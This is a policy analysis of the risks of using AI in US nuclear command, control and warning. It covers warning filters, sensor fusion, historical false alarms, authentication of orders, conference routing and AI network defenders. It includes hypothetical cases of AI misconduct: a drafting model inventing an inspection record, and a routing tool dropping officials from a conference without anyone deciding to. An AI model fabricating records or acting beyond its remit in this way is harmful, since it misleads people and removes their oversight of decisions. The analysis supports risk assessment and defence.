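A tool that searches technical manuals might give a technician the wrong torque for a bolt, or combine steps from two versions of a procedure. The technician can catch these errors by opening the cited page and working from the current manual instead of the model's answer. But a technician who reads only the cited passage will miss any warning elsewhere in the procedure that the model left out. The tool should open the whole procedure, and testers should ask it questions whose answers include known warnings. The tool also needs complete manuals to search, and the services told GAO that digitising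 theirs was still a challenge.

A model that **drafts documents** could write a maintenance report describing an inspection nobody carried out. This is more dangerous than inventing a regulation in a memo, which is easy to catch by looking it up. The false report could leave a fault in place and also enter the records that train the predictive model, which would then learn that the part was sound. The person who did the work should check each entry against the job log, the part's serial number and any measurements, because a supervisor who reads only the finished report can't tell that a plausible entry is false.

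In **training scenarios**, a confabulation might be an impossible missile flight time or an invented rule in an adversary's doctrine. Instructors can check both against reference material before the exercise. Repetition is a harder problem, because crews who see the same invented behaviour in many exercises may come to expect it. Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, warned in a paper for the February 2025 workshop about language models that write nuclear crisis scenarios and are then trained on them to support human decisions. The model's output would then draw on its own inventions as if they were evidence. Labelling every generated scenario and keeping it out of such training data would prevent this. War games used to advise leaders need stricter checks than exercises for crews.

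**Translating old software** into a modern programming language could make ageing systems easier to maintain. If the AI model doing the translation invents a function that doesn't exist, the new program will usually fail to build or run, and engineers will notice. A subtle change is worse because it can go undetected. For example, the old program might ignore a sensor reading of zero because it means the sensor is disconnected, while the new one treats zero as a real measurement. The new program might work normally for years, until a cable fails and it accepts the false reading.

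Engineers can look for differences between the two versions of a program by running both on the same inputs, including faulty data and rare conditions, and comparing the outputs. These tests cover only the cases somebody tries, but for a small, critical routine, engineers may be able to prove mathematically that the two versions always behave the same way. The risk depends mostly on what the software does. A program that counts spare parts belongs in the low-risk category, but one that checks launch orders does not, even if the same team maintains both.

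### Modelling how warheads age

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the American weapons laboratories, uses AI to speed up weapons development and to help model and simulate warheads. For example, scientists use a digital twin, a detailed computer model of an existing weapon, to study its ageing and performance. The Federation of American Scientists considers AI models of warhead ageing less risky operationally than AI in early warning or decision support, because the work is done largely within the Department of Energy.

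A wrong prediction could still lead the government to keep an unreliable component or replace a good one. Scientists cannot check a prediction by exploding a warhead, because the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, but they usually have months or years to compare it with other simulations, laboratory experiments and inspections of dismantled weapons.

The greater danger is that technical data about the weapons could leak from a poorly secured model, even if all its predictions were correct. A model trained on design data may reveal some of that data in its answers, and a thief who copied the model could query it repeatedly without anybody noticing. A leak would be worse than a bad forecast because the laboratories could not reverse it. They should therefore protect the trained model as strictly as the most sensitive data used to build it, keep it off outside networks, and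 test whether users can extract information they are not cleared to see.

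## Assessing early warning and attack assessment

Missile warning has four steps. Sensors detect a launch, computers track whatever is in flight, officers judge whether it is an attack, and someone presents that judgement to leaders. Most published rankings give these steps a single rating, as "early warning", although a program that filters out sunlight reflected from clouds has little in common with one that estimates for a president how likely an attack is.

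Old American figures give an idea of how much the steps filter out. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted the conference calls that command posts held about warning data from January 1979 through June 1980. The posts held 3,703 routine calls and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. They held four threat assessment conferences, which bring in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and no missile attack conferences, which would have brought in the president.

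### Detecting and tracking a missile

Infrared satellites detect a lot of heat that does not come from missiles. Rule-based software compares each reading with the signatures of known missiles and raises an alert if the reading passes a preset threshold. Engineers must keep the threshold low enough to detect every launch, so some false alerts are unavoidable.

The Space Force tracked more than 6,500 potential missile events a month in 2023, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*). That is roughly one potential event every seven minutes, but only about five real launches a month.

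Northrop Grumman's track-filtering software is a predictive model that uses dozens of features, such as an object's motion, speed and altitude, to estimate whether a track is real. In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real one. At that rate, operators would face about 240 false alarms per real event instead of 1,200.

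The perfect score on real launches is weaker evidence than it looks. If the study had the same mix of tracks as daily operations, only about 80 of its tracks were real launches. A filter that wrongly rejected one real launch in 28 on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of classifying all 80 correctly. The filter is also most likely to get new missiles wrong until it has been trained on them. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET that developers would have to add foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared.

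The risk depends heavily on whether a tool hides the tracks it rejects or only labels them. Sodders describes a tool that reduces the number of false events operators see, while Stengel describes one that labels a doubtful track and still shows it to the operator. Labelling is much safer, because an operator can't correct a wrong rejection without seeing the track.

This software would be part of the nuclear warning system. Northrop Grumman designed it for the Space-Based Infrared System, whose satellites would probably give the first sign of a missile attack. The Space Force expected to accept it for operations by March 2025, but there is no public confirmation that it did.

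A learned model is less useful for tracking ballistic missiles, because gravity largely determines their path once the motor burns out, and conventional software can calculate where they came from and where they will land. Hypersonic glide vehicles are harder to track because they manoeuvre and ground radars detect them late. Hruby and Miller suggest training a model on the flight characteristics of these weapons so that it can predict the target partway through the flight. The prediction would improve as the model followed the missile for longer, but leaders would have less time to use it.

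### Judging whether it is an attack

Detecting a launch correctly does not establish whether it is a threat. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for training. Sensors detected the launches correctly, but one missile appeared to threaten an unusual area, which led to a threat assessment conference. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) argues that AI may be good at detecting launches and still lack the political and military context needed to tell whether one is a threat.

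Rule-based software can help at this step by counting missiles, projecting impact points and alerting the right command posts. A predictive model could go further and estimate the probability of an attack.

NORAD's Pathfinder, which fuses data from over 300 sensors, does part of this work for aircraft by helping to identify objects in North American airspace. C4ISRNET's *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats it used to miss* (2021) reported that NORAD tested it with data from the day in 2015 when a gyrocopter landed in the middle of Washington. No single monitoring system had picked out the aircraft, but Pathfinder found it easily. The test is good evidence that combining data helps, but NORAD already knew what it was looking for, and the result does not show how many harmless objects the software would flag on an ordinary day.

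Pathfinder is mostly adjacent to nuclear warning. Its main source is unclassified civil aviation radar, according to BigDATAwire's *Preventing the Next 9/11 Goal of NORAD's New Streaming Data Warehouse* (2021), and Air & Space Forces Magazine gives its other name as "Air Threat Response". Civil radar does not help against a missile in space, but bombers and cruise missiles can also carry nuclear weapons. Janes' *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* also reports that Pathfinder will connect systems covering space as well as air, land and sea. If officers use its output to assess a missile attack, it should meet the same standard as nuclear warning software.

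In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies for a more ambitious system, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It would combine video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. It would have to produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Its alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to an analyst, to a system that a person merely supervises, or into "automated workflows".

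*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) treats the Pentagon's effort as a missile defence project, which would make it related to nuclear warning but separate from it. Missile defence is a good reason to want speed, because interceptors have to launch quickly and a mistaken launch may waste only an expensive missile. But some satellites and radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning. An automated alert good enough for aiming an interceptor could therefore reach officers who are assessing a nuclear attack, and they might not know whether anyone had checked it. The Defense Innovation Unit requires the software to record where its data came from, and it should also specify which other systems may receive the alerts.

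### How much an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

P(alarm) is the chance of any alarm, real or false. Suppose that one event in a million is an attack, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks but wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how the rule works:

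(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.01

About 1 per cent of this detector's alarms are real. The table covers 100 million events, 100 of them attacks, and shows what happens if officers also require an alarm from a second sensor of the same quality.

| Arrangement | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
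| Two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | About 99% |
| Two sensors, where the second repeats 10% of the first's false alarms | 98 | 1,000 | About 9% |

An alarm from the first sensor multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900, which is the probability of an alarm during an attack (0.99) divided by the probability of a false alarm (0.0001). An independent alarm from the second sensor multiplies them by another 9,900. But if the second sensor repeats 10 per cent of the first's false alarms, its alarm multiplies the odds by only 9.9. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this problem, because the second sensor's individual accuracy is unchanged.

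Requiring two alarms has a cost, because the system now misses two attacks in 100 instead of one.

The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If one event in 10,000 during a severe crisis were an attack, the same single alarm would have about a 50 per cent chance of being real. Officers therefore have good reason to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but they may also overestimate the danger and believe a false one.

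### How combining sensors can remove the second check

Dual phenomenology works because few things are likely to fool an infrared satellite and a radar at the same time. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a potential threat. Hays thinks a warning from the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. Hays and Saltini et al. may have different stages of alert in mind. With the invented figures above, though, a president woken by a single sensor's alarm would have a 1 per cent chance of facing a real attack.

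Engineers could replace the separate checks with one model that combines the raw infrared and radar data and produces a single probability. A good statistical argument for this is that two faint signals can be strong evidence together even if neither would pass its own threshold, and the model can use both.

But a single model can fail in ways that two separate systems would not. A software fault or a gap in the training data can affect how it interprets both sensors. It may also learn that a bright infrared plume nearly always comes with a radar track, because this was true of the launches in its training data. It could then treat a very weak radar return as confirmation whenever the satellite reported a plume. The radar would seem to confirm the satellite's warning while adding little evidence, as in the last row of the table.

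If officers receive only the combined probability, they can't tell whether the sensors disagree. It is safer to keep two detectors with separate software and training data, and to offer the combined estimate as an extra. Officers should also receive each sensor's data by a route that bypasses the model.

This matters more as the military adds new satellites in larger numbers. The older infrared satellites have the formal certification that nuclear command requires, but the new ones may not. Hays asks how much weight the new satellites' data should get. A model that combines certified and uncertified sources would in effect set that weight with a number hidden in its software.

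A warning can also go out before a second sensor confirms it. Hruby and Miller describe a case in which satellites have already observed launch preparations at a site. If an infrared satellite then detected a launch there, software could alert leaders immediately and update them as data arrived from other sensors. This would give leaders more time, but their first impression would rest on one sensor and an expectation of attack.

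Some warning systems already have fewer checks than others. Hays notes that the United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, leaving it more exposed to missiles from the south. In 2021 Hruby and Miller wrote that China relied entirely on ground-based sensors, although Russia was helping it to build a system that probably included satellites. In Russia's own system, they wrote, an automated warning goes to leaders while a duty officer can argue through a separate channel that it is a mistake. If a learned model produced that warning, its error could reach leaders before the officer's objection did.

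### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. A military aide phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. In a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Robert Gates writes that Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems had not reported any launches.

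NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data reached the live display. The National Security Archive calls the usual story, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Lin's argument that an AI system combining every sensor feed would have reported the simulated attack as real therefore holds only if the system received its data after the point where the simulation entered. A model connected directly to the satellites and radars would have had no attack to report. But a simple rule that compared the display with the sensor data would also have caught the error, and engineers could have checked that rule much more easily than an AI model.

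The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly turned some zeros into twos. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Its bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

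Officers realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and a submarine-warning radar also sent data directly to each command post, and those feeds showed no missiles. The numbers in the faulty data followed no sensible pattern and differed from post to post. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all as having already landed, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter.

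The June 1980 fault occurred after the computers had analysed the data, so a better model for recognising missiles would have made no difference. NORAD first tried a program meant to recognise the error if it happened again, but when it did, three days later, the program failed to stop it. NORAD then fixed the fault with ordinary engineering. It changed the format of the line-check messages, added codes that reveal whether a message has changed in transit, and installed a display that let it see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other posts.

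Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had evaluated the bad data correctly. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive discusses, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The usual explanation is that its infrared satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits him alone with preventing a retaliatory launch, which is probably too strong, since other people would have had to order one. They might have found the alarm easy to believe, though. Documents published by the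 National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike that year, so they would have assigned a higher prior probability to an attack.

The 1983 alarm is the one that a learned filter could most plausibly have prevented, because the error began at the sensor and had a natural cause. The filter's training data would have had to include similar reflections. A filter might also have helped in October 1979, when an American radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a missile launch. A filter would have done nothing about the faults in NORAD's computers.

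### Training on attacks that have never happened

No recordings of a large nuclear attack exist, so developers have to make synthetic data, for example by modelling how a rocket burns or how a hypersonic weapon flies. Hruby and Miller warn that synthetic data is no substitute for large amounts of real data. The Defense Innovation Unit nevertheless favours companies that can generate or use it, and for rare events there may be no alternative.

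Synthetic data reflect the assumptions of the people who make them. If developers always simulate an attack with hundreds of missiles, the model may learn to dismiss one that begins with three. Testing on data from the same simulator would not expose the mistake, so a separate team should build the test attacks. The tests should also include every recorded false alarm. Engineers have to keep simulated attacks away from the live system, as the 1979 incident showed.

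Synthetic attacks can also make a confidence score badly misleading. Developers often train a model on equal numbers of attacks and false alarms so that it has enough examples of each. Unless they correct for this, its scores will be accurate only if half of all events are attacks. The single detector in the example above would then report a 99.99 per cent probability of attack when the true probability was 1 per cent. The correction is easy if developers know how common attacks are, but for nuclear attacks they can only guess. A warning display should not present such a score as the chance that an attack is under way.

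An adversary could also deceive a model, because part of the model's training data comes from the adversary's own test launches. Deceiving two kinds of sensor in matching ways is much harder than deceiving one, which is another reason to keep their detectors separate.

Staff recognised the false data in 1980, but Senators Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the staff could have handled a real attack while still looking for the source of the error. A model that had learned to treat confused data as false might do worse than the staff.

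### Using a language model to summarise the warning

A language model could turn sensor reports into a short written warning. Most of the essential facts are already numbers: how many missiles there are, where they came from, when they will land and which sensors have detected them. Rule-based software can put these into a fixed template without inventing anything. A language model would be more useful for combining these facts with intelligence reports and other text, but officers would have little time to check what it wrote.

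The summary could also remove the clues that an alarm is false. In June 1980, officers noticed that the numbers changed erratically and that the command posts' displays disagreed. "The system reports 220 missiles" sounds much more believable than a screen on which missiles suddenly appear and are shown as having already landed. If every post received the same summary, officers would also lose the chance to notice such disagreements.

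Using a language model in the live warning chain is therefore high-risk and brings little benefit, and a template would handle most of the task better. A model could reasonably write up an incident afterwards, when staff have time to compare its account with the logs. If a military does use one during a live warning, officers should receive the sensor data first, and the model should not be able to change the alert level or call a conference.

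### Why the rankings disagree

The published rankings differ on early warning mainly because they cover different steps. Hruby and Miller's middle rating alone applies to uses ranging from comparing infrared signatures to predicting a hypersonic missile's target.

Software that labels doubtful tracks but leaves them on the screen poses a fairly low risk. The risk is higher if it deletes them, because a real missile could disappear from the screen without anyone noticing. A model that merges data from all the sensors into one probability of attack is high-risk even if it performs very well in tests, because officers could lose the independent check needed to discover its errors.

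### Whether better filtering gives leaders more time

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it would give leaders more time to decide. Hruby and Miller put the decision time in an intercontinental attack at about 15 minutes and think faster analysis could extend it. Hays adds that clearer warning data could allow longer discussions among more people.

Software can save only some of the time, however. Ground radars detect an intercontinental missile several minutes after satellites do, because the missile first has to rise into their view. Software cannot shorten that wait, although people might decide not to wait if it gives a high confidence score. The Defense Innovation Unit would like to cut the processing delay from five seconds to two, which is a small saving compared with the wait for radar.

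Filtering would help the staff who watch the sensors more. Removing 80 per cent of false tracks would leave them with one event about every half hour instead of every seven minutes, so they could examine each one more carefully. It would also reduce the danger, which Harold Brown mentioned to Carter in 1980, that people will ignore a real alarm after repeated false ones.

Any minutes that AI saves may not give leaders more time to deliberate. Mike Brown, who then ran the Defense Innovation Unit, told an interviewer that Pathfinder had "dramatically reduced their decision time", according to C4ISRNET. Operators had about 12 minutes to decide whether an air attack was under way, and the software had cut minutes from that. He meant this as praise, and it helps if leaders get the minutes that operators no longer need. But everybody could simply act sooner instead. A military that wants the extra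 time for deliberation has to write that into its procedures, for example by requiring radar confirmation before anyone asks the president for a decision, wherever the missile's flight time allows it.

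## Assessing communications and the transmission of orders

The nuclear system depends on communications to carry missile warnings to the president and the president's decisions to the forces. Hruby and Miller rated communications the least risky part of that system for using AI. Their rating is fair for software that monitors the equipment, but it understates the risk of software that decides who stays on a call, whether a message is genuine, or how to word it.

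### What the links must carry

Sensor data flow constantly to the people who assess warnings. Conferences need a steady two-way connection for several people at once. An order is very short, but every character has to arrive intact.

The Congressional Research Service notes that all this traffic must get through during and after a nuclear attack. An enemy may jam radio signals or attack the network's computers. A nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy electronics, and disturbs the atmosphere, which can black out some radio links. The Department of Defense expects some of its systems to work through these effects and others to fail for minutes or hours. It therefore has both an everyday network and a "thin-line" of secure, redundant links that should connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and certain commanders in any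 conditions. These links also have to last, because leaders may need to control the surviving forces to end a war. Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* lists control of those forces among the system's functions.

Much of the protection comes from having several kinds of link. *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, from the think tank CSIS, describes radio waves that follow the ground, waves that bounce off the upper atmosphere, and relays by aircraft and satellite. Frequency hopping, in which a transmitter jumps between frequencies in a pattern that the intended receiver knows, makes jamming harder. None of these methods requires AI. However, Cortino and Murphy note that experts frequently question whether the links would survive.

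### How a crew checks an order

Launch crews compare an Emergency Action Message with sealed codes they already hold. Hays adds that the codes are time-sensitive and that no one person has enough information to complete the critical steps alone.

The exact method of authenticating orders is secret, but textbooks explain the general cryptographic principle. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender puts the message and the key through a fixed calculation that produces a short code, then sends the code with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the codes match. Changing even one character of the message will almost certainly change the code. Somebody without the key can only guess, and if the code is 128 bits long, each guess has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right.

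A matching authentication code shows that the message came from somebody who had the key and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that only authorized people still have the key or that the president had good information.

Permissive action links provide a separate check at the weapon. The crew uses authentication to decide whether to obey a message, while the link, according to U.S. Air Force doctrine, prevents anyone from arming or firing the weapon until they enter an authorised code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says such measures are meant to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, so a lock that only delays it is still useful. A weapons designer quoted on a Columbia University web page compared the difficulty of bypassing a link to that of removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end, but little is public about how the links work.

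Hays suggests that AI could strengthen the checks at this stage, for instance by spotting anomalies, but warns that it could also remove the delay the designers wanted. Learned software would add little inside the lock, because comparing two codes requires no judgement. A model could reasonably monitor the lock's electronics for signs of wear, provided it cannot open the lock.

### Detecting faults and intrusions

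A monitoring tool learns what normal traffic and equipment readings look like, then flags departures from them. It might detect that a satellite terminal is drawing more power each week, or that a computer has begun contacting machines it never contacted before. Hays puts this kind of monitoring in his lowest risk tier.

The low rating is better justified for detecting faults than for detecting intrusions. A technician can open a failing terminal and confirm the fault, so engineers gradually build a record of confirmed faults. An intruder tries to look normal, so a lack of alarms may mean only that the intruder is hiding well. Engineers can train a model on known intrusions, but it may miss kinds that nobody has found.

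The risk also depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm wastes an hour if the tool only alerts a technician, but it could cut a launch centre off from its orders if the tool automatically disconnects the suspect machine. Such mistakes are most likely in a war, because traffic on a network with broken cables and failing satellites looks nothing like the peacetime traffic in the training data. An enemy could also provoke false alarms to make the network disconnect itself. On the thin-line, a tool should only raise alarms, and a person should decide whether to disconnect anything.

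An intrusion alarm can also act as an attack warning. Cortino and Murphy worry that a state might mistake AI-enabled harassment of its networks for an attack on its nuclear capabilities and blame the wrong country. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, report that Russian doctrine considers any attack on Russia's nuclear command system a potential justification for nuclear use. An alarm about unusual traffic on particular machines is fairly safe to pass up the chain, but one that also names a probable attacker, such as the United States, needs as much scrutiny as a missile warning and usually rests on weaker evidence.

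### Rerouting traffic around damage

Major General Ty Neuman, who directs planning at Air Force Global Strike Command, wants AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for an order. In remarks reported by TWZ, he said that a human operator would be unable to tell which of many paths an enemy had compromised, but that a human must stay in the loop because the AI's data might be corrupt. These positions are hard to reconcile, because an operator who can't judge the paths has little basis for checking the AI's choice. Neuman may have meant that the operator would confirm that the message itself was correct, but authentication already shows whether anyone has changed it.

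It is also unclear whether anything needs to choose a route for orders, because the United States already sends them by several routes at once. Suppose that after an attack five routes each have a 30 per cent chance of working, independently of one another. Sending the order by all five gives an 83 per cent chance that at least one copy arrives (1 − 0.7⁵). A tool that picks one of the five can't do better, even if it always finds a working route when there is one. The danger from a compromised route is also limited, because an enemy who controls it can block or delay the message, but the crew will reject any altered version. AI would help more by finding routes that nobody had planned to use, which Hays suggests it could do after a first strike.

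Conferences, however, need too much capacity to go by every route at once. They are where Hays's warning matters most, that automatic reconfiguration could bypass key decision-makers and so create a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority. Devolution is the passing of authority to somebody else, normally under rules written in advance.

In a hypothetical conference of six people, a damaged network can carry only five good connections, and the secretary of defense is on an aircraft with a weak link that keeps interrupting the call. Software designed to maximise average call quality would drop the secretary, and its measurements would show an improvement. Nobody would have decided to exclude the secretary, and the others might not notice for several minutes.

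Losing a participant from the call would not change the president's legal authority. The president alone can authorise nuclear use, and military advisers must then transmit and implement the order (Congressional Research Service, 2024). But the president would be deciding without someone who might have doubted the warning, and the people still on the call would have more influence.

A mistake about the command centres would be worse. Hays explains that if the ground centres stop working, a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. A routing tool that listed a working centre as out of operation could help cause that handover. The procedures presumably require more evidence than a network status display, but anyone proposing such a tool should have to confirm this.

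The effect would be different in Russia. According to Wehsener and colleagues, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a nuclear briefcase, and any two of them can activate the automated command system. Cutting off one official would therefore give each of the others a veto. Cutting off the president might leave the other two technically able to act without him.

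The best safeguard is a fixed list of participants that the software cannot change to improve call quality. If it can't connect everyone, it should show who is missing and let a person choose between dropping someone and accepting a worse line. A roll call after each change of route would catch most mistakes. Without these safeguards, Hays's medium rating looks too low for a tool that handles leaders' conferences.

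Engineers also have to test the tool alongside other software on the network. General Cotton called for research into the "cascading effects of AI models" in a speech covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024). For example, an intrusion detector might disconnect a relay, and the routing tool would then send that relay's traffic elsewhere. The detector might flag the rerouted traffic as suspicious and disconnect another relay.

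### Checking identities and signals

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought AI could help verify identities and signals. A trained classifier might compare a voice with earlier recordings of the speaker, or a radio signal with the known characteristics of a transmitter. It produces a probability that the two match, and somebody has to choose the threshold for accepting a message.

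The table compares a 128-bit code with a hypothetical classifier that accepts one forgery in 1,000 and rejects one genuine message in 1,000.

| | Cryptographic code | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Match or no match | A probability |
| Chance that at least one of 1,000 random forgeries succeeds | About 3 in 10³⁶ | About 63% |
| Genuine messages rejected | None, if the message arrives intact and the keys are correct | 1 in 1,000 |
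| Can it detect misuse of a stolen key? | No | Sometimes |

A stricter threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. The classifier's real performance could easily be worse than these figures. A capable forger would study what it accepts instead of making random attempts. And nobody has ever sent a genuine order to fire American nuclear missiles at an enemy, so the classifier might rate a real order as more abnormal than a forgery based on exercise messages.

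The classifier is still useful as an extra alarm. If it flagged a message with a valid code as coming from an unexpected transmitter, staff could check whether somebody had stolen the key. But the classifier must never be able to approve a message that failed the code check, because fooling the classifier would be easier for forgers than producing a valid code.

It is hard to decide whether spoofing-detection software should be able to delay a message that has passed authentication. A delay might stop a forgery, but an enemy could also trigger one to hold up a genuine order, and if the crew waits for the software's approval, the software can block that order. A state confident that its submarines will survive can accept a short delay more easily than one that fears losing its missiles. Doctrine should determine whether to allow a delay, rather than a threshold set by an engineer. Congress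 has stated that AI should not compromise the validation of communications from command authorities. Hays puts spoofing detection in his highest risk tier if it can trigger automatic retaliation.

### Composing and condensing messages

A language model that condenses a nuclear order could change when preparations begin, which could be disastrous. For example, it might shorten "Prepare to launch, but do not launch until you receive a second message" to "Prepare to launch once you receive a second message", which no longer tells the recipient to prepare now. In an office, the same kind of change rarely matters because work just starts a little late. The launch orders above are invented, and real ones are short encrypted messages that leave a model almost nothing to condense.

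If a model rewrote an order after the sender had added the authentication code, the code would no longer match, and the crew would reject a genuine order. Rewriting the order before the sender added the code could be worse, because the crew would receive the wrong order with a valid code. Rule-based software can avoid both problems by filling in a fixed format from options that a person selects. A second person can then check the result.

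Models should not repair damaged orders. A language model is good at guessing missing words, but a plausible guess can be wrong, so a crew that receives an incomplete message needs another copy.

Language models are much better suited to outage reports, requests for spare parts and exercise logs, because staff can check the originals. Conference transcripts are a borderline case. Hays writes that conferences follow a script, partly to ensure an accurate record of decisions. A model could draft a transcript for the archive, but nobody should rely on it during the crisis, since one missing "not" could reverse an adviser's recommendation.

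### Faked voices and video in a conference

A faked presidential voice should not be enough to order a launch, because the president also has to give codes from a card nicknamed the "biscuit" (Brookings, 2020). The discussion before the order is more vulnerable to impersonation, since speakers don't authenticate each statement with a code. A forger could imitate a commander and report that radar had confirmed an attack, or dismiss a real attack as a false alarm.

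Encryption makes it difficult to impersonate someone on a secure line, because the impersonator would first need access to an approved terminal. But encryption protects the connection and does not prove who is speaking. NC3 also relies on non-secure phone lines, according to the Pentagon's handbook. A crisis may begin with a phone call, as the 1979 false alarm did for Zbigniew Brzezinski.

Fakes can also do harm without fooling anybody, because leaders who know that fakes are possible may doubt a real adviser whose voice sounds strange on a damaged line. Setting detection software to catch more fakes also makes it flag more real voices, and static and compression make the two harder to tell apart. Generative tools that clean up poor audio could make matters worse by filling gaps with words that nobody spoke.

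Simple procedures offer better protection, and most will still work however realistic the fakes become. Participants can ask a speaker for a shared code, call back on a known line, or check a claimed radar confirmation with the radar site. These checks take time that leaders may not have, so staff need to practise them.

Leaders of rival states face a similar problem when they communicate in a crisis. The Nautilus Institute (2020) describes CATALINK, a proposed hotline based on "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible. It would let the recipient verify who had sent a message, but it would not stop a leader from lying.

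### Defending the network

Older nuclear networks were hard to hack partly because they were isolated from the internet. The Department of Defense expects cyber risks to grow as it moves to internet protocols. Hays argues that AI could detect disruptions and restore service faster than people. He cites work by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on autonomous agents that defend important networks. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that work to add AI to NC3 cybersecurity was continuing.

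AI has also become very good at finding software flaws, and the number it found surged in 2026. Attackers can use AI this way too, and participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop expected it to make hacking more efficient.

The military therefore has a strong reason to search its own code for flaws before an enemy does. Repairs to nuclear systems would probably be slow, however, because engineers have to make sure that each repair has not broken something else. In the meantime, a list of unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

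The main objection to AI defenders is that they give attackers new software to target. An attacker could tamper with the model, its training data or its updates, and a defensive tool is especially attractive because it often has access to much of the network. Wehsener and colleagues cite the SolarWinds attack of 2020 as an example of how insecure contractors can be. In that case the attackers compromised software for managing networks, a job close to the one an AI defender would do. Wehsener and colleagues also cite Stuxnet, malicious software that reached Iranian centrifuges even though their computers had no internet connection. They recommend that designers "assume breach", or plan as if an intruder were already inside.

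This objection applies much more to some tools than to others. A model that searches a copy of the code for flaws in an isolated laboratory adds no software to the live network, and engineers can confirm each flaw by reproducing it. A monitoring tool needs data from the live network, but engineers can supply it through a one-way link out of that network.

An autonomous agent that blocks traffic or changes settings can't work through a one-way link. It may still be worth using on the everyday network, where an attack could spread faster than people can respond and the thin-line remains as a backup. On the thin-line, a mistaken or hijacked agent could cut the last links between the president and the forces. The Federation of American Scientists recommends checking whether simpler upgrades could bring similar benefits with less risk. For the thin-line, the first options to compare are fewer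 connections and less software.

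## Assessing intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance cover the weeks and years before a launch, the point at which missile warning begins. During that time, analysts try to find a rival's launchers, judge whether its forces are preparing for war and work out what its leaders want.

Most of the tools for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance are adjacent to NC3 and do not need the certification that nuclear command requires. Shanahan argues that the debate over AI inside NC3 has drawn attention away from the influence of these adjacent systems. A government can forbid software to launch missiles, but leaders who read an ordinary intelligence report may not know that AI has shaped it, and so have no particular reason to question it.

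The argument is persuasive but hard to act on, because almost anything a government knows could influence a nuclear decision. Shanahan wants experts to map the possible influences, from the most likely to the most dangerous. It would be more manageable to start with the documents a president would see in a crisis and trace each important claim back to its origin.

### From an image to a briefing

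The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite imagery for the American government. Its operations chief, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, said in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* that an analyst first runs a computer-vision model to help identify which images deserve attention, then works out what they mean. The agency feeds the analyst's observations back into its AI systems. The vision model is a predictive model, so it typically outputs a label, such as "missile launcher", with a score. Whitworth (2024), then the agency's director, said that computer vision sometimes also turns its detections into written findings automatically.

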